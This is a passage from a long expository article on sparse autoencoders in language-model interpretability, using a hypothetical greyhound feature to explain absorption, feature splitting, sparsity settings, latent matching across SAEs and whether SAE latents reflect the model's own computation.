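At least two latents in public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have labels about dog breeds in general rather than a particular breed. One is latent 3262 in an SAE for GPT-2 small. Another is latent 41856 on Neuronpedia, from an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 25 of Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is labelled "references to specific dog breeds and their characteristics". OpenAI models wrote both labels by guessing from sample tokens and the latent's value on each.

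Neuronpedia also lists the tokens that a latent's direction would make more likely if it fed straight into the model's output step. For the Llama latent, these are forms of "breed", such as "breeds", "breeding" and "bred", which would suit text about cattle as well as dogs. For the GPT-2 latent, they are fragments such as "dden", "tein" and "owship". These have no obvious connection to dogs, but the four layers between this latent and the output may transform its contribution. The GPT-2 latent is active on 0.134% of tokens, or about one in 750. That seems high for dog breeds in ordinary web text, so the latent may respond to words that its label doesn't cover.

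Whether an SAE has a greyhound latent, and which direction that latent points in, depends partly on the people who train it. They choose the number of latents, how many can be active at once, the training texts and the random seed for its initial weights.

### A "dog" latent that is silent on greyhounds

Suppose a model represents a dog by adding a vector d to the activation, and a greyhound by adding g as well. The two vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. A text about a greyhound has the activation d + g. A text about some other dog has the activation d, if we ignore anything specific to its breed.

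An SAE with one latent along d and another along g rebuilds the greyhound activation by setting both latents to 1. As with the red triangle, a single latent along (d + g)/√2 rebuilds it equally well when set to 1.41, which lowers the sparsity penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ.

The SAE with the combined latent still needs a latent along d for all other dogs. That latent has to be zero for greyhounds, or the reconstruction would count d twice. Its encoder can achieve this by reading the activation along d − g, which gives d · (d − g) = 1 for another dog and (d + g) · (d − g) = 1 − 1 = 0 for a greyhound. A researcher who checked this latent on most texts about dogs would call it "dog", even though it doesn't activate on greyhounds. This effect, in which the greyhound latent takes over the dog direction for greyhounds, is called absorption.

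In the red triangle example, the SAE needed an extra latent for the pair because it still needed "red" for red squares and "triangle" for blue triangles. Absorption needs no extra latent. A greyhound is always a dog, so the SAE never has to represent g alone, and the combined latent replaces the one for g. If one text in 10,000 is about a greyhound, absorption lowers the average loss only slightly, but no part of the loss penalizes it.

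Absorption also affects the direction a researcher would report. The combined latent corresponds to the whole greyhound vector, not the step from "dog" to "greyhound". Its cosine is 0.71 with both d and g. If a whippet latent forms in the same way, the two breed latents have a cosine of 0.5 even when the model's steps to the two breeds are perpendicular. Deleting the greyhound latent from an activation would also delete "dog".

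Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases from none to complete. Their proof doesn't require the combined direction to have length 1, so the penalty for a greyhound falls from 2 to 1 rather than to 1.41. They also trained SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four perpendicular features. Each latent matched one feature when the features occurred independently, but when one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the parent's latent did not activate whenever the child was present.

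Absorption was incomplete when the features followed a less regular pattern. When the parent's strength varied slightly, its latent activated at 0.22 instead of 1 in one case where the child was present, and at 0 when the parent was a little weaker. In another test, the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, as a feature for the word "Greyhound" might in text about the bus company. The parent's latent then activated at 0.67 when both were present. So if a dog latent activates only weakly on greyhounds, the SAE's training could be the cause, even if the model represents a greyhound as fully a dog.

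### First letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using first letters, because the right answer is known for every token. Their prompts gave examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on Gemma-2-2B's activations at that word, then found the SAE latent whose encoder vector was closest to each probe. In every SAE they tested, the latents classified the letters worse than the probes did.

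In one SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 responds to words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", activates instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it contributes a similar amount in the probe's direction.

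Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model's answer depends on that contribution. Deleting latent 1085 lowered the score for S, relative to other letters, far more than deleting any other latent. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, deleting what remained of the latent had no significant effect. The model therefore used information about the first letter even though the latent that seemed to represent it was zero.

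To measure how common absorption is, they looked at words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the letter's own latents were inactive. They counted a word as absorbed if a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates. The count is probably too low because it leaves out words on which the main latent is weakly active and words where several latents share the letter's direction.

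Absorption requires only that one concept always comes with another. Breeds meet that condition as well as spellings do, since every greyhound is a dog, though Chanin and colleagues didn't test kinds of animal. They do suggest that a "dogs" latent could absorb "starts with D". By the same logic, a greyhound latent could contain one part for "dog" and another for "starts with G".

### Wider dictionaries and different starting points

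Splitting is less misleading than absorption. In another of the Gemma SAEs, one latent responds to words that start with a lowercase "l" and another to words that start with a capital "L". A researcher who finds both can combine them into "starts with L" without missing a group of words. Similarly, a small SAE might have one latent for dogs, and a larger one might have latents for hounds, terriers and toy dogs. The number of latents for dogs depends on the size of the SAE, even though the model is the same.

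A larger dictionary can't always isolate a breed in one latent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of activations. An ordinary ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out greyhounds only if such a boundary can separate all of them from everything else. Several latents that are all active together can sometimes pick out greyhounds when no single latent can, since each can exclude different animals.

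For example, no single direction could pick out the border collie at the centre of the flat surface, but a group of latents can surround it. The set "dogs other than border collies" is harder to pick out, because any group of latents active on all four outer breeds is also active on everything between them, including the collie. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting isn't a universal solution, especially when an SAE has to separate a child concept from the rest of its parent concept.

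Leask and colleagues, who broke the Einstein latent into parts, also compared SAEs of different widths by matching their decoder directions. They concluded that SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning one standard set that any good SAE would approach. Absorption could explain part of this result. One component of the Einstein latent was "words starting with a capital E", which we would expect if the latent had absorbed a first-letter feature.

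Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting values, changes its latents. A latent that appears in only one SAE may still correspond to a real feature. Suppose a model has separate features for 200 equally common breeds and each SAE has room for 20 of them. If the seed decides which 20, only about 2 of one SAE's breed latents will appear in another, although all 20 correspond to real features. The absence of a greyhound latent from one SAE would therefore be weak evidence that the model has no greyhound feature.

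### How many latents may be active

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Researchers usually treat it as a trade-off between a simpler description (lower L0) and a more accurate reconstruction (higher L0). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some values are wrong, because an SAE with too few active latents mixes concepts that tend to occur together.

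An SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately when a latent is tilted away from the concept's direction. Suppose every greyhound text contains the vector g, and 60% of greyhound texts also contain a perpendicular vector r for racing, both at strength 1. If the SAE can use only one latent per text and that latent points along g, the reconstruction leaves out r in every racing text, so the average squared error is 0.6. If the latent points along 0.8g + 0.6r instead, its best value on a racing text is 1.4 and the error is 2 − 1.4² = 0.04. On other greyhound texts, its best value is 0.8 and the error is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The average error is then 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.17, less than a third of the error for a latent along g.

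Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs that limit the number of active latents directly, instead of penalising their values, can also mix correlated features if the limit is too low. Their artificial data had five features, of which two were active on average, and one tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 (average number of active latents) of 2 found all five. They started another SAE with the correct latents but set its L0 to 1.8, and training added some of the common feature to each of the other four latents. When the common feature tended to be absent when the others were present, training added a negative amount of it. Most pairs of concepts rarely occur together, so a greyhound latent could contain small negative amounts of many unrelated topics.

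With 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, training an SAE with an L0 of 5 distorted every latent. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures of features, but many latents were correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions had 4.88, so a researcher who chose between them by reconstruction error would reject the correct one.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing. If a latent stands for one concept, its direction should have almost no overlap with most activations, since most texts don't contain that concept. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of over 100 classification tasks, each using only a few latents. Many public SAEs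 have an L0 below 100, the usual target in Karvonen's GPT-3 example. If 200 is about right for models with one or two billion weights, an L0 below 100 is probably too low for GPT-3.

But there may be no single L0 that suits every latent. In Gemma-2-2b, an L0 of 750 seemed to make some latents cleaner and others more mixed. A researcher could choose an L0 that works well on average and still get a distorted direction for greyhounds.

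### The case for atomic features

Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg accept in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that SAEs vary in all these ways, but argue that a fixed list of features could underlie this variation. They postulate the sparse sum f(x) = Az(x) described earlier, with at most K of M features active. They also require that if two sets of at most K feature values differ, the resulting activations differ by at least a fixed fraction of that difference. The three directions at 120 degrees break this condition if all three can be active at once, because they sum to zero, which is also the activation when no features are active.

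By the uniqueness theorem mentioned earlier, no other list that satisfies this condition can reproduce every activation exactly if it has the same M and K, if it needs fewer than K active features, or if it is shorter than M and needs fewer than 2K active features. The theorem assumes that, for every choice of K features, some texts activate only those features, and that the features' strengths vary enough across these texts that no finite set of spaces with fewer than K dimensions contains every combination of strengths.

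Texts about greyhounds don't satisfy the richness condition. A choice of K features that includes "greyhound" but leaves out "dog" would need texts about greyhounds that aren't about dogs. The condition also fails for a model that stores the greyhound as a sum of fifty attributes, because real dogs have only a small share of the possible combinations. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which list of features is right in the cases where researchers disagree about breeds.

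#### Recovery in smaller dictionaries

Nobody can train an SAE that is known to contain every feature, so Peng and colleagues also prove a "recovery principle" for smaller ones. An SAE with m latents, the right sparsity and a near-optimal loss recovers the most common features of its training data. Specifically, it recovers any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. This result requires that, for any two features, each often occurs without the other.

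They explain the idea with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person wants to mention a tree with no sidewalk nearby, which takes both "sidewalktree" and another new word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better across enough different situations.

The guarantee is weak for rare features. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i². The combined frequency of all features beyond the m-th is then proportional to about 1/m, so the guarantee covers roughly the √m most common features if the constant is 1. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, that is about 360 features, and "greyhound" is surely not among the 360 most common concepts in general text. Covering the 100,000th most common feature would take about ten billion latents. Peng and colleagues found that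 SAEs recover far more features than this in simulations, so the true limit is probably much less strict.

The proof has a separate version for a child that never occurs without its parent, and this version guarantees less. A large enough SAE will have latents that are active on nearly the right texts for both parent and child, but their directions may differ from the model's. The greyhound activation shows why, since d + g can also be written as 3d + (g − 2d). In both sums the second direction is active only for greyhounds, but g − 2d is 63 degrees away from g. Other positive numbers could replace the 2, with the 3 changed to match, within the limit set by the condition that keeps combinations apart. So even if the theory is correct, it supports a conclusion about when a greyhound latent is active, not about which direction the model uses for the breed.

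#### The three predictions

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that many latents in a small SAE reappear in every larger one. Two latents counted as a match if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7, the threshold Paulo and Belrose had used, and each latent could have only one match. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match at each of the five larger sizes. Comparing activation values instead of directions gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

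These matches can't be coincidence, since two random directions in Gemini's 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But the threshold is too low to detect absorption. The combined latent (d + g)/√2 has a cosine of 0.707 with both d and g, so it could count as a match for either a pure "dog" latent or the step from dog to greyhound. A latent that counts as persistent by this threshold may therefore change from one to the other as the SAE grows.

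The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts also share latents. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair. Some pairs shared training texts, because one of the five was the full collection. For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and the median was 1%, so similar data alone don't make every method find similar directions. PCA is a weak baseline, though, because it returns arbitrary mixtures when several patterns are about equally strong.

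The third prediction is that the latent for a parent concept can disappear as SAEs grow and then return, which contradicts the usual view that latents only become narrower. For example, "dog" could be a parent with two children, the breeds greyhound and whippet. With room for one latent, the SAE does best with "dog" plus a little of each breed, a latent that is active on both breeds. With room for two, it does best with "dog and greyhound" and "dog and whippet", so no latent is active on all dogs. With room for three, it can have "dog", "greyhound" and "whippet" as separate latents.

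Peng and colleagues observed this for words that begin with "a". The table shows the share of words on which the latent for "a" was active, in SAEs for the Gemini model:

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

An SAE with 2,048 latents had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each containing some of the direction for "a". An SAE with 131,072 latents had a latent for "a" and one for each of the four groups. The overlap between latents for such prefixes also fell, from a median cosine similarity of 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the largest.

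They also tested hierarchies of places and of species, which are the closest to breeds. At every level, the average F1 score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. In the largest Gemini SAE, they found 114,762 pairs of latents that behaved like parent and child, including a chain from "Music" to "Jazz" to "John Coltrane". An individual musician is about as narrow a concept as a dog breed, so an SAE can have latents that narrow alongside broader ones.

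This seems to conflict with the finding by Chanin and colleagues that wider SAEs have more absorption. Sparsity may explain the difference. Peng and colleagues let 32 latents be active in their small SAEs and 128 in their largest. When they let 128 be active in the smaller SAEs too, the dip for "a" disappeared, which suggests that too strict a limit was the main cause of the splitting. But Chanin and colleagues doubt that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is enough to remove absorption. Nobody has shown that the parents return in a model like GPT-3.

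Other researchers build the hierarchy into the SAE's dictionary, as in the Matryoshka SAE (Bussmann and colleagues) and Tree SAE (Cao and colleagues). In a Matryoshka SAE, the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without the rest. If "dog" is in the first part and "greyhound" isn't, the dog latent has to respond to greyhounds too. Peng and colleagues think large ordinary SAEs with the right sparsity would reduce the need for such designs.

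The main limitation is that both models are text-embedding models, which produce a single vector for a whole text, used for example to search for texts with similar meanings. GPT-3's activations for single tokens also contain information about spelling, position and likely next words, so a list of topics that describes an embedding well may describe a residual stream badly. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test.

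### What counts as a match

These comparisons depend on what it means for two latents to be the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that similar directions don't imply similar activity, or the reverse, even when both SAEs rebuild every activation perfectly. One SAE might have a latent for racing greyhounds and another a latent for pet greyhounds, both along g. Their cosine is 1, but they are never active on the same text. If every dog in the texts is a greyhound, a latent along d and one along g are always active together, although their directions are perpendicular.

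The choice of measure can matter a lot when a latent splits. Suppose a larger SAE replaces a "dog" latent with 25 latents that have the same direction as the original, each covering one breed and 4% of the original's squared activity. Each new latent has a cosine of 1 with the old one, but its activation similarity is only √0.04 = 0.2, by a formula that Suvorikova and colleagues derive. With a threshold of 0.7, all 25 are possible matches for "dog" by cosine, but none are by activation similarity. A breed latent would need 49% of the old latent's squared activity to match by activation similarity.

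A researcher can also compare how deleting each latent changes the model's output. If the later layers act linearly, the similarity of the two effects is the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the directions after those layers have transformed them. In that case, latents that are never active together have no similarity of effect, while latents with perpendicular directions can have the same effect if later layers turn both directions into one. This comparison is the most relevant to whether two greyhound latents correspond to the same feature of the model, because a feature is something that later layers use.

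Suvorikova and colleagues also allow partial matches. They weight each latent by its average squared value, then distribute that weight over the other SAE's latents so that, overall, as much as possible goes to latents active on the same texts. A small adjustment spreads the weight more evenly. They compared two SAEs for a tiny model of children's stories, which differed only in their seed, and found a latent in each for words such as "mom" and "dad". Almost all of the first latent's weight (98.75%) went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight. The second latent therefore covered most of what the first did and a good deal more, which a yes-or-no match would not show.

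They also compared seeds in GPT-2 small and two other models. The strongest latents, which held half of the total weight, accounted for 16–29% of the mismatch between SAEs, while the weakest, which held a tenth, accounted for 28–40%. A latent for one breed would be rare and probably among the weakest. Peng and colleagues report that about 70% of latents persist on average, but the rate may therefore be lower for a greyhound latent, especially since they too found that common latents persist more often.

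### Agreement as evidence about the model

If greyhound latents with similar directions appear in SAEs trained with many different seeds, they must result from something in the activations rather than from chance in one training run. But SAEs with the same training objective also share its biases. As the example with fifty attributes showed, the sparsity penalty favours a greyhound latent even if the model stores only attributes. SAEs trained on such a model would therefore probably all contain one, whatever their seeds.

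Agreement between SAEs is better evidence when they differ in a way that would remove a suspected bias. For example, an SAE might combine "dog", "thin" and "fast" into a greyhound latent because activating one latent reduces the sparsity penalty. To test this, a researcher could raise the number of latents that may be active. If separate latents for "dog", "thin" and "fast" replace the greyhound latent, it was probably a combination. If the greyhound latent still appears at several settings, that explanation is less likely, although a combination that occurs often enough might also remain.

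Nobody outside OpenAI can train an SAE on GPT-3, so agreement between SAEs could tell us something about it only if the SAEs were trained on different models. In the largest SAEs for the Gemini and Nemotron models, Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 matching latents out of 131,072 at a correlation threshold of 0.7, and 27,000 at 0.5. One shared latent was for milkvetches, a group of plants, so even separately trained models can have very specific latents in common. Still, at the stricter threshold, more than 90% of latents had no match in the other model. Both models also learned from human writing, in which the same words occur together, so a shared latent could reflect those regularities without either model using it as a unit.

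*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims about a feature from the weakest, that it is present in the activations, to the strongest, that it helps explain the network's computation. Agreement between SAEs supports claims near the weaker end. To support the stronger claims, a researcher has to change the feature inside the model and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

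## Patterns in the activations and concepts the model uses

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns only from activations, so it could have a latent that reliably detects greyhounds even if GPT-3 doesn't use a matching concept in its computation. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, by Chughtai and Bushnaq, distinguishes the concepts a model uses from "features of the activations", which are patterns that help to explain the statistics of one layer's activations. One way to define these features is as the units that give the shortest description of those activations, in bits.

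"Features of the model" are the variables that structure the model's own computation. We would find them by drawing a diagram of the whole model, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it helps compute, and choosing the variables that make the diagram simplest. Using "feature" only for these variables and "pattern" for the others is clearer.

The two definitions can favour different units, because the units that give the shortest description of the data may not give the simplest diagram of the model. Suppose a model represents 20 breeds with six attributes, three for each breed, and later layers have one circuit for each attribute. If naming a dictionary entry takes 10 bits, describing a greyhound takes 30 bits with attribute entries and 10 with a greyhound entry. But a diagram with breeds as units needs arrows from each breed to three circuits, or 60 arrows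 in all, while a diagram with attributes as units needs only six.

### Patterns that no later layer reads

Data can contain structure that a model doesn't use. Suppose a small model receives two numbers, x and y, and computes x + y. In all the data, y equals x², so the inputs lie on a parabola, and an SAE could learn latents for different parts of it. But the model doesn't use the parabola. It would add 1 and 5 like any other pair, even though (1, 5) is not on the curve. Chughtai and Bushnaq also say that no model of finite size can use every relationship in its training data, so its activations may be harder to understand than the model itself.

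Text about greyhounds has a distinctive combination of words, such as "track", "muzzle" and "sighthound". Activations contain information about the words in the text, so those for greyhound texts could form a cluster even if no later layer uses the cluster as a unit. For example, later layers might predict "track" from "racing" and "kennel" from "dog". An SAE could then have an accurate greyhound latent even though the model has no greyhound feature. Such a mismatch is less likely for patterns that help to predict the next word, because using them lowers the training loss.

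Even when the model does use a pattern, an SAE may divide it differently than the model does. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a curve in ten dimensions that an SAE covers with 500 latents and the model covers with 100 directions. Suppose the SAE's latents are evenly spaced, but the model puts 60 of its directions on the 5% of the curve that matters most for its predictions. The SAE then has 25 latents on that part and 475 on the rest, where the model has 40 directions. Every latent responds to a real part of the curve, but few match one of the model's directions. In GPT-2 small, SAEs do divide a token's position in the text in this way, though this doesn't show how the model divides it.

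Another mismatch arises when several neurons together compute one function. Suppose three neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and the next layer adds the results with weights 1, 2 and 2. For whole numbers from 0 to 3, the total is x². If x is 3, for example, the activation is (3, 2, 1) and the total is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The next layer uses only the component along the direction (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), but the activations also vary along two directions perpendicular to it. An SAE has to reconstruct that variation too, and the activations alone don't show which direction the next layer uses.

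Chughtai and Bushnaq's version uses ten neurons, which leaves nine directions unread. They also imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions at once, so the groups of ten neurons overlap. The latents of an SAE might still look meaningful, because each would be active mainly on texts that need one function. But the latents would interact with the next layer in a very complicated way. Their remaining example has the same problem as the red triangle, since the SAE learns "blue square" when the model uses colour and shape separately.

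### Replies to the argument

One commenter replied that researchers can change a pattern in the activations and see whether the output changes as expected. This would reveal a greyhound latent that the model doesn't use. Chughtai and Bushnaq accepted that such tests give some information about whether a pattern has effects, but asked how a researcher would know what the model should do after the change, and how they could distinguish a real feature from a direction that merely has a high cosine similarity with it. If the model uses g and a latent's direction is 0.9g plus something else, adding that direction to the activations will still make the model write about greyhounds.

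Another commenter argued that SAEs are valuable mostly because they find concepts that people can understand, even if the model divides them up differently. On this view, knowing that GPT-3's activations distinguish greyhounds would be useful even if GPT-3 computed with attributes instead of breeds. The response was that the same defence works for individual neurons. Their values describe an activation perfectly, and every feature is some combination of them, but the hard part is finding the right combinations. If that requires information about later layers, the activations of one layer are not enough, which is all that Chughtai and Bushnaq claim.

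A commenter who tried the squaring example used gradients to find the direction that the next layer uses. A gradient lists how much the output changes when each neuron's value changes slightly. In the three-neuron network, the gradient is (1, 2, 2) for every input, which is a multiple of that direction. This method solves the example, but it uses information from outside the layer.

One of the post's authors agreed that it has no conclusive argument and said this was why the title has "may be". The post's examples prove that patterns in the activations can differ from the model's features, but they don't show how often this happens in language models. One commenter replied that it's hard to know how relevant theoretical toy examples are. A layer's activations also contain everything that later layers need from it, so they are a reasonable place to start looking.

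### What gives a latent its meaning

Smith, who doubted that networks represent everything as directions, also doubts that the texts on which a latent is active can give it a fixed meaning. Following Wittgenstein, he argues that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. When he studied how small Pythia models (a family of open language models) handle grammar, he found latents that marked a noun as singular or plural. Judging by the texts on which they were most active, many of these latents seemed to stand for something more specific. Similarly, a latent labelled "greyhound" could, in a particular circuit, only mark a noun as singular, so that the model writes "runs" and not "run".

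We also can't tell from a latent's label how the model recognises the concept. Smith gives the example of a latent for Arabic, which could respond only to the alphabet or also to grammar. Similarly, a greyhound latent might respond only to the tokens of the name or also to "the thin dog that races at tracks". Only a response to the description would show that the model connects it with the breed.

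Smith extends his point about tacit knowledge, which he had illustrated with how a knight moves in chess, to the chess program AlphaZero. AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it searched through many possible continuations. The preference must appear somewhere, but the reasons for it may not appear as variables. He suggests that circuits may often come first, with features as a by-product. In a later review, Smith said that he should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis "wrong" in the title. He thinks versions of it that also require every direction to have one understandable meaning were probably never viable, because they lead to an infinite regress. If all knowledge had to be a stored representation, the model would need further knowledge to use that representation, and so on, so at some point it must simply act on its input.

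For similar reasons, Stefan Heimersheim asks for evidence from the weights. In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, he proposes a test with five real latents and five invented ones that have similar properties. If the real ones are features of the model, a researcher should be able to pick them out from the weights, with no dataset and at most one prompt. The squaring network passes easily because the next layer's weights have a dot product of 3 with the real direction and 0 with an invented one such as (2/3, −2/3, 1/3). In a language model, thousands of weight vectors overlap slightly with every direction, so the difference would be much harder to see. Heimersheim hopes experiments will show that models process their features in a special way, for example by suppressing small errors around them.

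He imagines a model that has never seen Wikipedia and an SAE trained on data that include it. The SAE would probably learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, although the model had no use for a dedicated direction for it. He objects to latents that exist only because a concept is common in the SAE's training data, but he doesn't mind if the SAE misses a feature because those data lack the concept. An SAE trained on posts from a greyhound-racing forum, for example, would probably learn latents for greyhounds whether or not the model uses that concept. Training the SAE on the model's own training data wouldn't remove the problem, because the model is likely, but not certain, to use a concept that is common there.

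### Latents from untrained models

If an SAE's latents depend largely on the data, even a model that has learned nothing might yield latents that people can interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of the trained models and of several versions with random weights. In one version, they replaced every trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest, and a third was the model before any training. As a control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so "hound" had no consistent vector.

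Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each of 100 latents from each SAE. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether those tokens were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and randomised versions, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than in the larger models. Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores could distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones.

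Random weights can leave sparse structure in the input intact. If an input is a sum of a few directions, written Dz, multiplying it by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same few active parts along new directions. An untrained GPT-3 would give the token "hound" a fixed vector, so an SAE could have a latent for that token. The label "the word hound" would then predict the latent's activity well, even though the model had learned nothing about dogs. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their input sparser, but did not determine which explanation matters more.

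Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate trained models from randomised ones, the spread of each latent's activity over different tokens. This spread grew in later layers of trained models, while in randomised models most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A greyhound latent that is active only on the breed's name may therefore reflect the input more than anything the model has learned. The latent would be more informative if it were also active on the word "it" in a sentence about a greyhound, or at the end of a description that never names the breed.

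Heap and colleagues claim that a high average interpretability score doesn't show that SAEs find more in trained models than in randomly initialized ones, but they don't rule out that SAEs do. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a commenter reported that other interpretability researchers considered the results valid but partly a product of the labelling procedure.

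### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. Each activation was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had the ideal settings for this data, 3,200 latents with a target of 20 active at once. Of the four types of SAE they tested, TopK fixes the number of active latents for every activation, while the other three apply a softer limit.

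When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they reproduced about 67% of the variance in the activations. One of them had latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. In a more realistic setting, where some directions were thousands of times more common than others, every type reproduced about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of which were among the most common.

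A dog breed would do poorly by this standard. Based on the distribution of frequencies, the most common 9% of the directions each appeared in more than about one activation in 40, and the most common 43% in more than about one in 1,100. A greyhound feature would probably appear in far fewer than one in 1,100.

But in one respect, recovering features from the artificial data may be harder than recovering them from GPT-3's activations. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so reading one of 20 active features produces an error of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45, compared with 0.09 for 100 active features in GPT-3. Korznikov and colleagues argue that recovery would be even harder on real data because real features are correlated. These two differences have opposite effects, so the 7–9% isn't an estimate for a language model, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct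 directions there either.

They then trained SAEs on real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and restricted what some of them could learn. One version had its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another had its encoder's vectors fixed. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The soft-frozen SAEs came close to the normal ones on reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85), interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and classification of concepts from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72).

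In the last comparison, Korznikov and colleagues tested editing by replacing some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". They checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French. The soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence against learned directions than it looks. A latent in a soft-frozen SAE can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start r and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to r, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It could therefore point substantially towards the greyhound direction. SAEs with a fully fixed decoder are a stricter comparison. Their editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variance reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of SAE, so learned directions help with these tasks.

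In classification with a single latent per concept, one type of SAE scored 0.70 whether its decoder directions were learned or random. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given direction has a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. A latent in an SAE with random decoder directions could therefore be active on greyhound texts and still have a decoder direction almost perpendicular to the one the model uses, so its accuracy as a detector doesn't show whether the breed is one direction. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

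### A task with known variables

A fairer test of SAEs might compare them with variables that we already know a model uses. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) did this for GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had traced the circuit that completes these sentences and found three relevant variables: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of them comes first.

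Makelov and colleagues computed a vector for each value of each variable. For "the single name is Mary", they averaged the activations over all prompts with that property and subtracted the average over all prompts. To change Mary to Alex, they subtracted Mary's vector from an activation and added Alex's. They checked whether the model made the same prediction as when they inserted the activation from a real prompt about Alex. These supervised vectors worked well and provided a standard for evaluating an SAE's latents.

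The SAEs had to make the same edits by changing only two latents. Basic SAEs did much worse than the supervised vectors, while two newer designs came close. But Makelov and colleagues had trained all these SAEs only on this kind of sentence. Basic SAEs trained on general web text did even worse, and replacing the model's activations with these SAEs' reconstructions made the model worse at the task. An SAE for GPT-3 would have to cover all kinds of text, so the result for SAEs trained on web text is more relevant to the greyhound.

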